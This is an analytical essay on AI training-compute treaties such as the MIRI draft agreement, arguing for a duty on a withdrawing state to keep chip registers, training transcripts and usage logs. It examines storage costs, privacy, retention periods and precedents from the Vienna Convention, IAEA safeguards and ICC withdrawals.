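# Keeping AI training records and compute logs after a state leaves an AI agreement

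## Why records matter after a state has left

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing power a state may use to train an AI system, with inspectors to check compliance. Like most arms control treaties, these agreements let a state leave. Under a duty to keep records after exit, each state would promise on joining that if it ever leaves, it will preserve the evidence of what it did with its AI chips while it was a member. That evidence is mostly the state's own files (lists of chips, logs of what the chips worked on, saved copies of the models they trained), which nobody else can replace if the state deletes them.

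Suppose that a state with a data centre of 10,000 advanced AI chips belongs to an AI agreement. It gives notice, waits out the notice period and leaves. A year later, an engineer who used to work at the data centre tells a foreign government that the chips spent five days on a training run well above the permitted size, some months before the state gave notice. The engineer says the operator declared the work as ordinary customer service. The state denies it. The remaining parties to the agreement have satellite pictures of the building, the chip lists that the state submitted, and the engineer's word. This evidence does not settle what the chips were doing in those five days, and the files that could settle it are in the state that left, if they still exist.

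### What there is to keep

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run adjusts these weights until the model does its tasks well. Training runs use AI chips, which do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Analysts usually measure a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, after NVIDIA's H100 chip. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes.

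Anyone who knows what the chips were doing can easily estimate the count. An H100 in efficient use performs about 10^15 operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them perform about 10^19. Over five days, or 432,000 seconds, that comes to about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But the estimate depends on knowing that all the chips worked on one job, for how long and how hard, which satellite pictures don't show. A usage log has this information because it records which work ran on which chips, when, for whom and for how many chip-hours.

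During a training run, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, mainly so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and the last one is the finished model. An outsider who has two neighbouring checkpoints, and the code, data, settings and random seeds used between them, can repeat that stretch of the run and check whether it produces the same numbers. This makes a checkpoint good evidence, but it is also the model itself, so anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

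Files are easy to alter, but hashes make changes detectable. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A state that has handed over a file's hash therefore cannot later swap the file without detection.

### The MIRI draft

No treaty limits AI training. In September, the U.S. and China agreed to hold talks and open a channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After their presidents met again in November, Donald Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account described AI staying "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The most specific point from that meeting concerns human involvement in military decisions, not training (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed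 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Only draft agreements can therefore show what a duty to keep records would apply to. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, by which it means AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles and a commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would receive declarations, coordinate inspections and serve as the verification body.

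The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and are monitored, while runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. The draft caps further training of finished models, including those made before the agreement, at 10^23 FLOP. Sets of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity must be kept in declared facilities.

These numbers are less precise than they look. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, but it counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues count in 16-bit terms or in the format the run used, whichever gives the higher total. A log that gives a FLOP figure without a number format is therefore ambiguous. It is also unclear what counts as one run. The MIRI definition covers any process that adjusts a model's weights, including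 fine-tuning, but Articles II and IV have no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A state could split a large run into smaller ones, each under the ceiling, and an investigator would have to follow the model's checkpoints from first to last to notice.

The draft lets the verification body examine a good deal while a state is a member, but people outside the state hold much less of it after the state leaves.

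| Record | What a member must do | Who has it the day after exit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register: location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and how the chips connect | Submit it within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days | The verification body, the United States and China |
| Chip transfers | Give 14 days' notice and wait for approval; supply custody records if the verification body wants them | The verification body, the United States and China |
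| Code and data of runs above 10^22 FLOP | Open them to supervised review before the run starts; inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility | In the main, the leaving state alone |
| Checkpoints of monitored runs | Hand them over on request, the final model included | The verification body has those it requested, the leaving state has all of them |
| Work done on the chips | Declare it, if the verification body chooses that method, and allow reruns of declared work | The verification body has the declarations and rerun results, the operator has the usage logs behind them |

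The United States and China appear in the table because, under Article X, the verification body must pass on to both of them everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. (If one of the two is the state that leaves, it takes with it a copy of what everyone else has declared.)

The rule against taking data out of the facility protects sensitive training data, which can include health records, trade secrets, banking data and classified material. Few states would sign an agreement without some such protection. But when a state leaves, the rule also keeps the most revealing evidence with that state, which has the most reason to destroy it.

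The chip register does not fill the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days. The same chips could complete more than seventy runs of that size in the 90 days between two updates, and the register would be accurate and identical at both. Even a tenth as many chips could finish one such run in less than twelve days.

On-site monitoring might well have caught the five-day run. Article VII provides for continuous verification at declared facilities, by methods that may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. But the same article allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sites that matter to national security, and the commentary describes research on AI verification as nascent. The example assumes that monitoring missed the run. Later checking would otherwise add little, since a run that inspectors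 caught at the time would already be on file.

### What the draft requires of a state that leaves

Article XV lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from older treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In that time it must help certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. After it leaves, other states may still, as a last resort, take what the draft calls protective actions against it, such as cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters and using military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, they must first try milder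 measures such as sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the certification and the removal of chips go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

These terms all concern machines. The version of the clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article XV*, has nearly the same terms and no provision for keeping records. None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft sets a period for which a state must keep its training records, and none mentions those records in connection with withdrawal. The closest the draft comes to requiring a state to explain itself is Article XI, under which a party that receives a question about its compliance must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. The Executive Council may also ask a non-party for information, but the non-party has no corresponding duty to reply.

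The draft leaves several details of monitoring to annexes that do not yet exist, and a rule on keeping records could go there. The omission does not look deliberate. The commentary on withdrawal discusses further ways to make exit harder, such as switches that would let each great power permanently shut off the other's chips, licences that lapse when a state leaves, and data centres in third countries, but all of them concern hardware. Miotti's earlier treaty also focuses on hardware. Under it, states report the amount and location of their hardware, but its articles on general obligations and monitoring contain no duty to keep records.

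### Keeping and producing

Filling the gap requires two obligations. The leaving state would have to preserve its records unaltered for a set period (a duty to keep) and let the verification body examine them on request (a duty to produce). Whether either duty can bind a state after it has left depends on the treaty's wording.

The MIRI draft requires members to produce registers and declarations, provide checkpoints on request, and open their code and data to review, but it includes few duties to keep any of this material. A member could delete its training code days after showing it to inspectors without breaching any express provision. In the example, even a leaving state that was willing to cooperate might truthfully say it had nothing to show.

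I think a treaty should put the duty to keep records and the duty to let others inspect them in separate clauses. Treaty-makers might want to combine them on the ground that records nobody may look at are useless, but the two duties place different burdens on the state that accepts them.

A state can keep its records without revealing anything, because the files can stay under seal in its own territory, and it pays only for some storage and guards. Producing the records means letting foreigners read material that may include military secrets, at a time when relations are probably bad. A state might therefore accept a duty to keep records but refuse a duty to produce them, and if a single clause imposed both, the state would reject both. Deletion is also permanent, whereas a refusal to produce records leaves the evidence intact, and the same government or a later one can reverse the refusal.

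The final checkpoint of a banned training run fits this scheme badly because it is both the best proof that the run took place and the thing the agreement exists to prevent. The remaining parties may want it destroyed more than they want it preserved.

### What later checking is for

If the records in the engineer's story survive, the remaining parties would first want to know whose breach it was. Article IV prohibits a state from conducting a run above the ceiling or permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct one, and requires it to report and halt any such run it discovers. Ordering the run is different from discovering it and keeping quiet, and both are different from being deceived by a private company. The engineer may not know which of these the government did or experienced, but the remaining parties could tell from customer names in a usage log or from a dated approval.

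The answer affects what the remaining parties do next. Article XII permits protective actions only if they are necessary and proportionate, and only on credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence or is about to. An old training run does not meet that test by itself, though a model that survives from it might help to meet it. A run of twice the permitted size whose weights the operator erased calls for a different response from a run one hundred times too large whose model is still in use. Without records, the remaining parties must guess which they face, and they could err in either direction. A state that complied until it left and then wiped its disks cannot show that the engineer lied, so a compliant state also has a reason to want the files kept.

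Some states that leave will want to come back, perhaps under another government. None of the draft's fifteen articles sets terms for readmission. The remaining parties would presumably first ask which models the state has and when it made them, because the draft's limits already depend on dates. A model older than the agreement falls under the lower limit for further training. The parties would similarly need to distinguish the models a returning state trained as a member from those it trained outside the agreement, and they could hardly do that without dated records.

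The leaving state's records can also help resolve suspicions among the remaining parties. Article VIII forbids states to assist banned research across borders, and its commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. If the five-day run had a foreign customer or supplier, the leaving state's logs may be the only place where the name appears. Until someone checks them, each remaining party could suspect any of the others of having helped. Scher and colleagues fear that one state's withdrawal to race for superintelligence could lead others to withdraw, and unresolved suspicion would give them another reason to do so.

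### Past conduct and future capability

Article XV instead gives more weight to what a leaving state can do next than to what it did before. There is a serious argument for this. If superintelligence would endanger everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, the remaining parties should spend the notice period getting the chips out of the state. On this view, the earlier training run no longer matters once the chips are gone. Trying to assign blame may even do harm, because a government that expects to be charged with a violation has less reason to cooperate. A sensible negotiator might offer to overlook past conduct in return for the chips.

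After its chips are removed, a state can still have the model weights they produced, which fit on a disk. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the specific removal clause in Article XV covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so smaller sets could stay behind. Scher and colleagues point out, in another context, that controls on training are no longer enough once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to use. The team also keeps its know-how. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If the banned run tried out such a method, the team can use it again on fewer chips. The evidence for that is in the training code, so counting hardware would not reveal it.

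Article XV requires a certificate that a state is unable to deploy dangerous AI. Nobody can certify this without knowing which models the state has, and that depends on its past training runs.

If a state leaves the agreement, keeps its chips and refuses inspections, the remaining parties will still have to judge how far its AI work had progressed when it left. The state will probably refuse to produce its records as well, so the others will depend on whatever records they secured beforehand. The forward-looking view is right that records will not slow such a state down in the first days, since a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents passes 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

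## Choosing which records to keep and for how long

A treaty has to name the records a leaving state must keep, because a state told only to keep its "relevant records" would decide for itself what was relevant. To settle a dispute like the one over the five-day run, investigators need the chip register, the training transcripts and the usage logs. Some of these would fit on a memory stick, while others would fill tens of thousands of hard disks, and some contain secrets that a government would guard closely.

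### The chip register

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a chip register in which owners report every chip and its location to a central regulator and update the entry when they sell a chip.

Investigators can use the register to work out the most that a state could have computed. In 90 days, a site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If someone alleges a larger run at that site in that time, either the allegation or the register is wrong.

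The duty to keep records should cover the paperwork behind the register, such as delivery notes, repair tickets and scrapping certificates, because the remaining parties already have the register but not these documents. A chip that the state wrote off as broken in March could be running in an undeclared building in April, and the paperwork would give investigators a starting point.

The register itself takes up little storage. At a kilobyte per chip, a register of a million chips is one gigabyte, and saving a new version every 90 days for ten years takes about 40 gigabytes.

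A leaving state gives away nothing more by keeping its own copy of the data centre register, because the other parties already have the register by the time it leaves. A government could still reasonably see the register as a list of targets. It shows where the data centres are and how powerful they are, including military ones, and the MIRI draft allows force against a leaving state's AI hardware.

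### Training transcripts

A training transcript consists of a run's checkpoints and the code, data, settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) that go with them. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centre operators keep a registry of these transcripts.

Investigators can use a transcript to establish how large a training run was, what data and methods the developers used, which model it produced, and whether it started from scratch. Scher and Thiergart propose starting training from random weights generated from a set seed, so that an inspector can regenerate them and detect a large run that a developer has split into small ones. If the starting weights don't match, the run continued an earlier one, and the two should count together. Developers doing lawful fine-tuning would have to name the checkpoint they started from.

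A government that hid a training run will not have filed a transcript for it, so investigators will have to look in the usage logs for hours that are unaccounted for.

Transcripts are large because the checkpoints in them are large. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes about 14 terabytes (TB), or 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the training algorithm uses. A developer might plausibly save a checkpoint every hour, because large clusters break down often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Over 100 days, hourly saving produces 2,400 checkpoints, or about 34 petabytes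 (PB; one petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). At the paper's early-2026 price of about 500 euros for a 28 TB disk, storing them takes about 1,200 disks and costs about 600,000 euros.

A state that obeyed the MIRI draft would need far less storage. A 100-day run on 10,000 H100s uses 86 times as much compute as the draft allows. A run on the same chips that stopped at the limit would leave only about 28 hourly checkpoints, which fit on 14 disks.

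To save space, it is better to keep fewer full checkpoints than to keep only the two-byte weights. With only the weights, nobody could resume the training exactly as it happened, and the checkpoints would lose most of their value as evidence. One full checkpoint a day for 100 days fills 50 disks, but anyone who later repeats the training between two checkpoints must redo a day of it instead of an hour.

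Secrecy is a much harder problem. Scher and Thiergart call this registry "highly private" and suggest encrypting it except when it is in use at a data centre that both sides trust. In some of the futures they consider, model weights and designs are among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Late checkpoints are nearly finished models, so a state that keeps hundreds of them has to guard them all. Stored at two bytes per weight, each checkpoint's weights fit on a single disk.

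Some of these secrets, such as training methods, lose value with time, though the weights of a dangerous model do not become safe in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency. At that rate, a five-year-old method needs about 240 times as much computation as a current one. A government might therefore let inspectors see old training code that it would have withheld when the code was new.

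### Usage logs

Of the three kinds of record, only usage logs can show what all the chips were doing all the time, so a hidden run has to appear in them as a false entry or a gap.

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-detail log that records whether each job was training or inference (running a finished model), which model and project it belonged to, and how large it was. They think a state could probably fake such a log, for example by entering one large job as several small ones. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya also expects overall figures, such as the share of computing that goes to training, to be too coarse to reveal covert development.

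Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose much fuller logs. They want AI companies to publish how they divide their computing between research and other uses, with outside auditors checking the figures. Every entry would give the type of chip, the time window and the number of chip-hours. The other fields depend on the work:

| Work | Who | What it used | Links to other entries |
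|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Login key | Model, number of tokens (word fragments), usually the text | Whether the output later fed into training |
| The company's own use of its models | Login key | Model, number of tokens, usually the text | Research jobs launched; whether the output fed into training |
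| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, usually the text | The work it was monitoring |

One research entry in the sample log shows a training script, a data mixture and 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. Even at the speed of the slower H100, those hours amount to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to need advance approval under the MIRI draft. An investigator could look for the approval and, if there was none, ask the job's owner why.

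Links between entries matter because a single training run can be spread over several of them. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Dean and Larsen classify the practice as the company's own use of its models, so the practice and the learning can appear as separate entries. Without links, an investigator might not realise that two modest jobs were parts of one large run.

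A treaty would need some fields that Dean and Larsen leave out. Dean and Larsen record the type of chip but not its serial number, so nobody could match an entry to the chip register. Their research entries also have no field for the model. To follow a model from one run to the next, investigators would need the hashes of its weights at the start and end of each job. They would also need the number format to count the FLOP.

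Idle chips also need their own entries. Dean and Larsen propose that companies estimate idle time, which is 7% of all computing in their example. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 7% over 90 days comes to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the five-day run. They think better auditing could keep the error in their accounts to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for judging how a company divides its computing, but it is too imprecise for a limit on single runs.

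With complete logs, investigators can do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. They add up the work they have confirmed, subtract it from what the registered chips could have done, and see whether enough is left for a banned run. The logs must record the hours the chips actually worked, because training often repeats calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared at 10^25 FLOP used 1.5 × 10^25. A state could hide other work in a gap of that size.

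Completeness would matter even if the agreement limited something other than the size of training runs. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that almost any restriction on AI research could be evaded in the same way, by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

### What the disks cost

The largest published storage estimate covers the traffic leaving a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues assume a cluster of 100,000 chips that serves customers at full speed all year. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and the data centre sends every token in a separate wrapper of about 200 bytes. The traffic comes to 1,260 PB a year, which would need 45,000 disks costing about 22.5 million euros. Cankaya and colleagues put this at under 1% of the data centre's cost. The operator keeps the traffic data, and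 the verification body keeps only the hashes, which devices on the network cables compute as the data passes. The hashes take up at most another 200 PB.

Cankaya and colleagues deliberately chose wasteful assumptions, and say that better formats could reduce the total by several orders of magnitude. Three bytes are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 200,000. If the operator stores only the tokens and can rebuild the wrappers exactly, so that the hashes still match, the year's output shrinks to 19 PB.

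Log entries without any text are even smaller. If an average answer has 1,000 tokens and its entry takes 500 bytes, the cluster generates about 3 PB of entries a year.

| Record | Volume | 28 TB disks | Price of the disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of a million chips, ten years of versions | 40 gigabytes | a memory stick | negligible |
| Log entries without text, 100,000 chips, one year | 3 PB | about 110 | about €56,000 |
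| The same year's output, stored as tokens | 19 PB | about 680 | about €340,000 |
| The same year's output as sent, upper limit from Cankaya and colleagues | 1,260 PB | 45,000 | €22.5 million |
| Transcript of a 100-day run, trillion parameters, hourly checkpoints | 34 PB | 1,200 | €600,000 |

These prices leave out spare copies, electricity, replacement disks and guards. The records also accumulate, because a state does not know years ahead when it will leave. Storing ten years of traffic from one such cluster in the most wasteful format would cost 225 million euros, perhaps nearly a tenth of the data centre's cost. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Stored as tokens, the same ten years would cost about 3.4 million euros, so a negotiator who says that storage is unaffordable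 probably has a different objection.

### Secrets and customers' data

The serious objections will come from security services, which will worry most about the transcripts, and from privacy regulators, which will worry about the text of customers' conversations with the models. These conversations can include medical questions, legal problems and company plans. The longer an operator keeps the text, the more chances someone has to steal it or a government has to search it.

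Some customers pay for zero data retention, a promise that the company will delete their text at once. Dean and Larsen respect this promise by including text in their logs only where it doesn't apply. If the operator in the engineer's story had listed its supposed customers as having zero data retention, nobody would expect to find their text.

The token counts would still help. At the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, 10,000 chips serving customers at full speed for five days produce about 8.6 trillion tokens. If the log shows a hundredth of that, the chips were either mostly idle or doing something else. But an operator that lies about the customers can also lie about the counts, and checking the counts requires the traffic itself. Cankaya and colleagues' method requires the operator to keep everything it may later have to match to a hash, so the operator cannot also keep a promise to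 delete that data.

One solution is to serve these customers on chips that could not have taken part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections can carry text to customers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. For these pods, the state would keep records of the wiring, the network settings and the inspections, none of which contain personal data.

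However, pods of 128 chips are too large for the MIRI draft's ceiling, because one such pod of H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about 90 days. A pod of 16 would need almost two years, but could not hold the largest models. Scher and Thiergart also warn that new training methods may get around the limits on connections, and that such slow connections may be usable only for text, not images or video.

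For all other customers, the operator could keep a sample of the text. It would first hand over hashes of all its traffic, and a lottery that neither side controls would then pick one minute in every hundred. The operator would keep the text from those minutes and could delete the rest. If it disguised a five-day training run as customer traffic, about 72 of the run's 7,200 minutes would be in the sample. For each of those minutes, it would need customer text that matched the hashes, so it would have had to invent the text before handing them over. Investigators could test that text by running the declared model again.

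A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs a denser sample because it reaches the ceiling in 167 minutes. If the operator keeps one minute in a hundred, there is a 19% chance that the sample misses the run. If it keeps one in twenty, the chance falls to about 0.02%, and the operator can still delete 95% of the text. The method works less well against a run on a small share of the chips, because most of the traffic in each sampled minute would then be real.

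Whether an agreement needs the text depends on its rules. The MIRI draft limits the size of training runs, so the text matters only as proof that the chips were not training. Cankaya also considers rules that would ban certain uses of AI, such as covert influence campaigns. To check those rules, investigators would have to examine what the models wrote, and a sample taken for a different purpose could easily miss the relevant text.

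### When the period should start

If the retention period ran from the day a record was created, as it does under many record-keeping rules, a state could destroy evidence of a violation soon after leaving the treaty, or even before. Suppose the treaty requires states to keep records for five years from creation. A state that carried out a banned training run four years before its exit took effect could lawfully destroy the records one year after leaving. If the run took place six years before exit, the records could already be gone. A government that had broken the treaty could time its exit around the date its most incriminating records expire.

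The retention period for all records from a state's membership should run from the date its exit takes effect, rather than the date it gives notice. With 12 months' notice, a five-year period counted from the date of notice would end only four years after exit. The state also continues to create records during those 12 months, when it may be most tempted to break the rules.

Drafters could overlook that this starting point also restricts deletion during membership. A record that has to survive for years after exit must still exist on the day of exit, so the state cannot delete it before then, however old it is. This is a small burden for registers, log entries and transcripts, but for the sampled text it would mean accumulating private conversations for as long as the state remains a member. The verification body could let the state delete old samples once it has checked them, but it couldn't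 return to them if an engineer came forward later.

### How long the period should be

The retention period must be long enough for someone to raise a suspicion, for the verification body to request the records and argue about access, and for experts to check them. If the suspicion arises two years after exit, the argument over access takes one year and the checking takes six months, the period must be at least three and a half years from exit.

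This assumes that the experts already have a data centre that both sides trust, because the leaving state is very unlikely to send its transcripts to a rival's computers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that such a data centre would take one to six years to develop. If none exists when the state leaves, the minimum retention period could rise to nine and a half years.

The time before a suspicion arises is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose that a hidden breach has a 20% chance of coming to light in each year after exit, and that the steps after that take 18 months. Keeping records for five years would let investigators finish in time in 54% of cases. Keeping them for ten years raises this to 85%, and for twenty years to 98%. Extending the period from five to ten years adds 31 percentage points, but another ten years adds only 13. The real chances are unknown, and former employees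 may be more likely to talk soon after they leave or after a change of government. Still, five years is too short unless nearly all breaches come to light quickly.

Domestic laws set both shorter and longer periods. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to keep their technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. Article 19 requires them to keep the system's automatically generated logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. Neither rule applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

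Keeping logs for six months may be enough to investigate a faulty hiring tool, but it would be useless in the engineer's case, where the logs would have been more than two years old when the engineer came forward.

The US Export Administration Regulations require exporters to keep records for five years. The period starts at the latest of several events, including the export, any later re-export or diversion that the exporter knows of, and the end of the transaction. Like Article 18, this rule counts from an event rather than from the document's date, so there is precedent for counting from a state's exit. Investigators could also use exporters' records to check a chip register, since the records show which chips a company sold abroad and to whom.

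A sensible treaty would require the leaving state to keep the register, the log entries and the transcripts for ten years after exit, and the sampled customer text for five. The text should be kept for less time because the privacy risk grows each year, and investigators would still have the log entries after it is deleted. As long as the files stay sealed, the extra years cost little beyond the guards and some replacement disks, though some governments will say that ten years is too long for a state that has left the agreement.

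Any fixed period gives the state a reason to stall. If the verification body requests a transcript nine years after exit, the state could argue about access for a year and then lawfully delete it. Under US export rules, a company may not destroy a record that an agency has requested unless the agency agrees in writing. A treaty could do the same, provided that each request names the facility and the dates. Otherwise the remaining parties could request every record in the tenth year and extend the duty indefinitely.

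## Drafting a duty that outlasts membership

Unless the drafters provide otherwise, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to carry it out. A retention period that starts on the day of exit runs entirely after the state has left, so the drafters need to state expressly that the duty to keep records continues after exit.

### The default rule

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules on leaving treaties. Article 70 releases a state "from any obligation further to perform the treaty" once its withdrawal takes effect, but preserves "any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties had already created by carrying the treaty out. Both rules apply unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it treats much of the text as customary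 law, so both governments would probably argue a dispute in these terms.

Suppose an AI agreement requires members to keep usage logs for five years but has no rule about the logs of a state that leaves. The state in the engineer's story leaves and deletes its logs the next morning. Whether it may delete them depends on which half of Article 70 applies.

The state's lawyers would argue that each day of storage is a new act of performance, and that Article 70 ends the duty to perform. The other side would answer that the duty attached to each log when the operator wrote it. On this view, the five-year duty is like a loan taken out under a treaty, which a state must repay even after leaving because the debt arose during its membership.

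The debt argument needs a limit. If every duty that began during membership survived withdrawal, a state that had once registered its chips might have to report their location for ever, and leaving would change very little. A sensible limit would be that only duties with a definite object and a fixed end survive. This would preserve a duty to keep the log of 3 March for five years, but not a general duty to "maintain adequate records".

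The release argument also has an awkward result, because the state with the most to hide could escape the five-year rule by leaving the treaty. Article 31 of the Convention requires interpreters to read a treaty in the light of its object and purpose, so a tribunal might refuse to let a state destroy evidence simply by leaving. But a tribunal uses purpose to choose between possible meanings of a treaty's words, and this treaty doesn't mention whether the duty to keep records continues after a state leaves.

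The better reading is probably that exit releases the state from its duties over records that nobody has asked for. The debt argument is considerably stronger where the verification body requested particular files before exit, because the request created a specific obligation while the state was still a member. The case for a surviving duty to produce records is weaker than the case for a duty to keep them, because opening a file to inspectors after exit is future performance, however old the file is.

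### Responsibility for an old breach

A state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, whichever reading is right. That responsibility can outlast the duty itself, as it did in a 1990 arbitration between France and New Zealand. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, the two governments agreed that two of the agents would spend three years at a French military base on the Pacific atoll of Hao. France took both home early, and the three years had run out by the time the arbitrators ruled. They found France responsible for breaking the agreement but declined to order the agents back to Hao because the duty to keep them there had expired.

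A state that left an AI agreement without a records clause would be in a similar position. It would still have to answer for the five-day training run, but nobody could require it to keep the logs. If the release reading is correct, it could lawfully delete them after leaving. The remaining parties would have a valid claim that they might never be able to prove, unless they could draw conclusions from the fact that the files were missing.

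### The gap in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspections have this gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. It works under agreements with the states that belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

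Its record-keeping rules require the state to keep separate accounts for each part of its nuclear programme, detailed enough to work out how much material should be there at any time. The state must also keep operating records, including calibration data, the steps staff took during a stocktaking, and what they did to trace the cause of any accidental loss. Inspectors may examine all of these records. Paragraph 53 requires the state to retain them for at least five years but does not specify when that period begins.

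Paragraph 26, however, keeps the agreement in force only while the state is a party to the NPT, which it can leave on three months' notice. If a reactor operator fills in a logbook a week before exit, the five-year duty to keep it may end after only that week. Paragraph 26 also weakens the debt argument, because the state and the IAEA expressly agreed when the whole agreement ends and made no exception for records.

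The omission may follow from the safeguards' purpose. Paragraph 28 gives their objective as the "timely detection" of diverted material, and drafters who hoped to catch a diversion within months had little reason to think about ten-year-old logbooks. They did provide for continuity when a state sends nuclear material abroad, since the IAEA ends its safeguards in the sending state only once the receiving state has taken over responsibility.

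A state that leaves loses its protections along with its duties. Paragraph 5 bars the IAEA from sharing what it learns from inspections, apart from limited disclosure to its own board and staff. Paragraph 22 sends most disputes to arbitration. A government willing to show its logbooks after leaving could no longer rely on either paragraph. A clause that extends only the leaving state's obligations would therefore give it a good reason to refuse.

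### How the International Criminal Court's clause has fared

Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a state's withdrawal takes effect one year after it gives notice, or later if it chooses. The state must still meet obligations that arose while it was a party, including unpaid contributions. It must also continue to cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began before its withdrawal took effect. The Court may continue to consider "any matter which was already under consideration" by then.

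Burundi gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the ICC. In September 2017, a few weeks before the exit took effect, the ICC's Prosecutor asked the judges under seal to authorise an investigation. The judges found that Burundi's obligations arising from their authorisation would survive because they had issued it before the exit took effect. Ochoa (2026), in *A Not So Clean Break*, relates this reasoning to Article 70 of the Vienna Convention and concludes that Burundi must cooperate until the investigation and any trials that follow are over. The ruling supports the debt argument for records requested before exit, although the judges had an express clause to rely on. It has had little visible effect inside Burundi, where Ochoa describes continuing murders and disappearances with almost complete impunity.

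The Philippines was a harder case because it left before the Prosecutor had asked to open a formal investigation. In February 2018 the Prosecutor announced a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation, of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". The Philippines gave notice five weeks later, and its withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. The Prosecutor did not ask to open an investigation until May 2021. Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, where his lawyers argued that the Court had lost jurisdiction over the case when the country left.

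The ICC Appeals Chamber rejected this argument in its *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). All five judges agreed that a state must ordinarily be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction. Four held that a preliminary examination begun before a state leaves is a matter "under consideration", which Article 127 preserves. Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze dissented on that point. The majority thought it would defeat the Statute's purpose if a state could escape by giving notice as soon as it learned of the Prosecutor's examination. They also accepted that the right to leave would mean little if the Court could act against former members indefinitely.

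Duterte's counsel told GMA Network that the judgment leaves unclear when an examination becomes a matter before the Court, and that an investigation might now open "even twenty years down the line". The objection has some merit, because the majority's reasoning sets a firm date by which an examination must have begun but no equally firm date by which it must lead to an investigation. Drafters of a records clause can avoid this problem by specifying both the first and last days of the duty.

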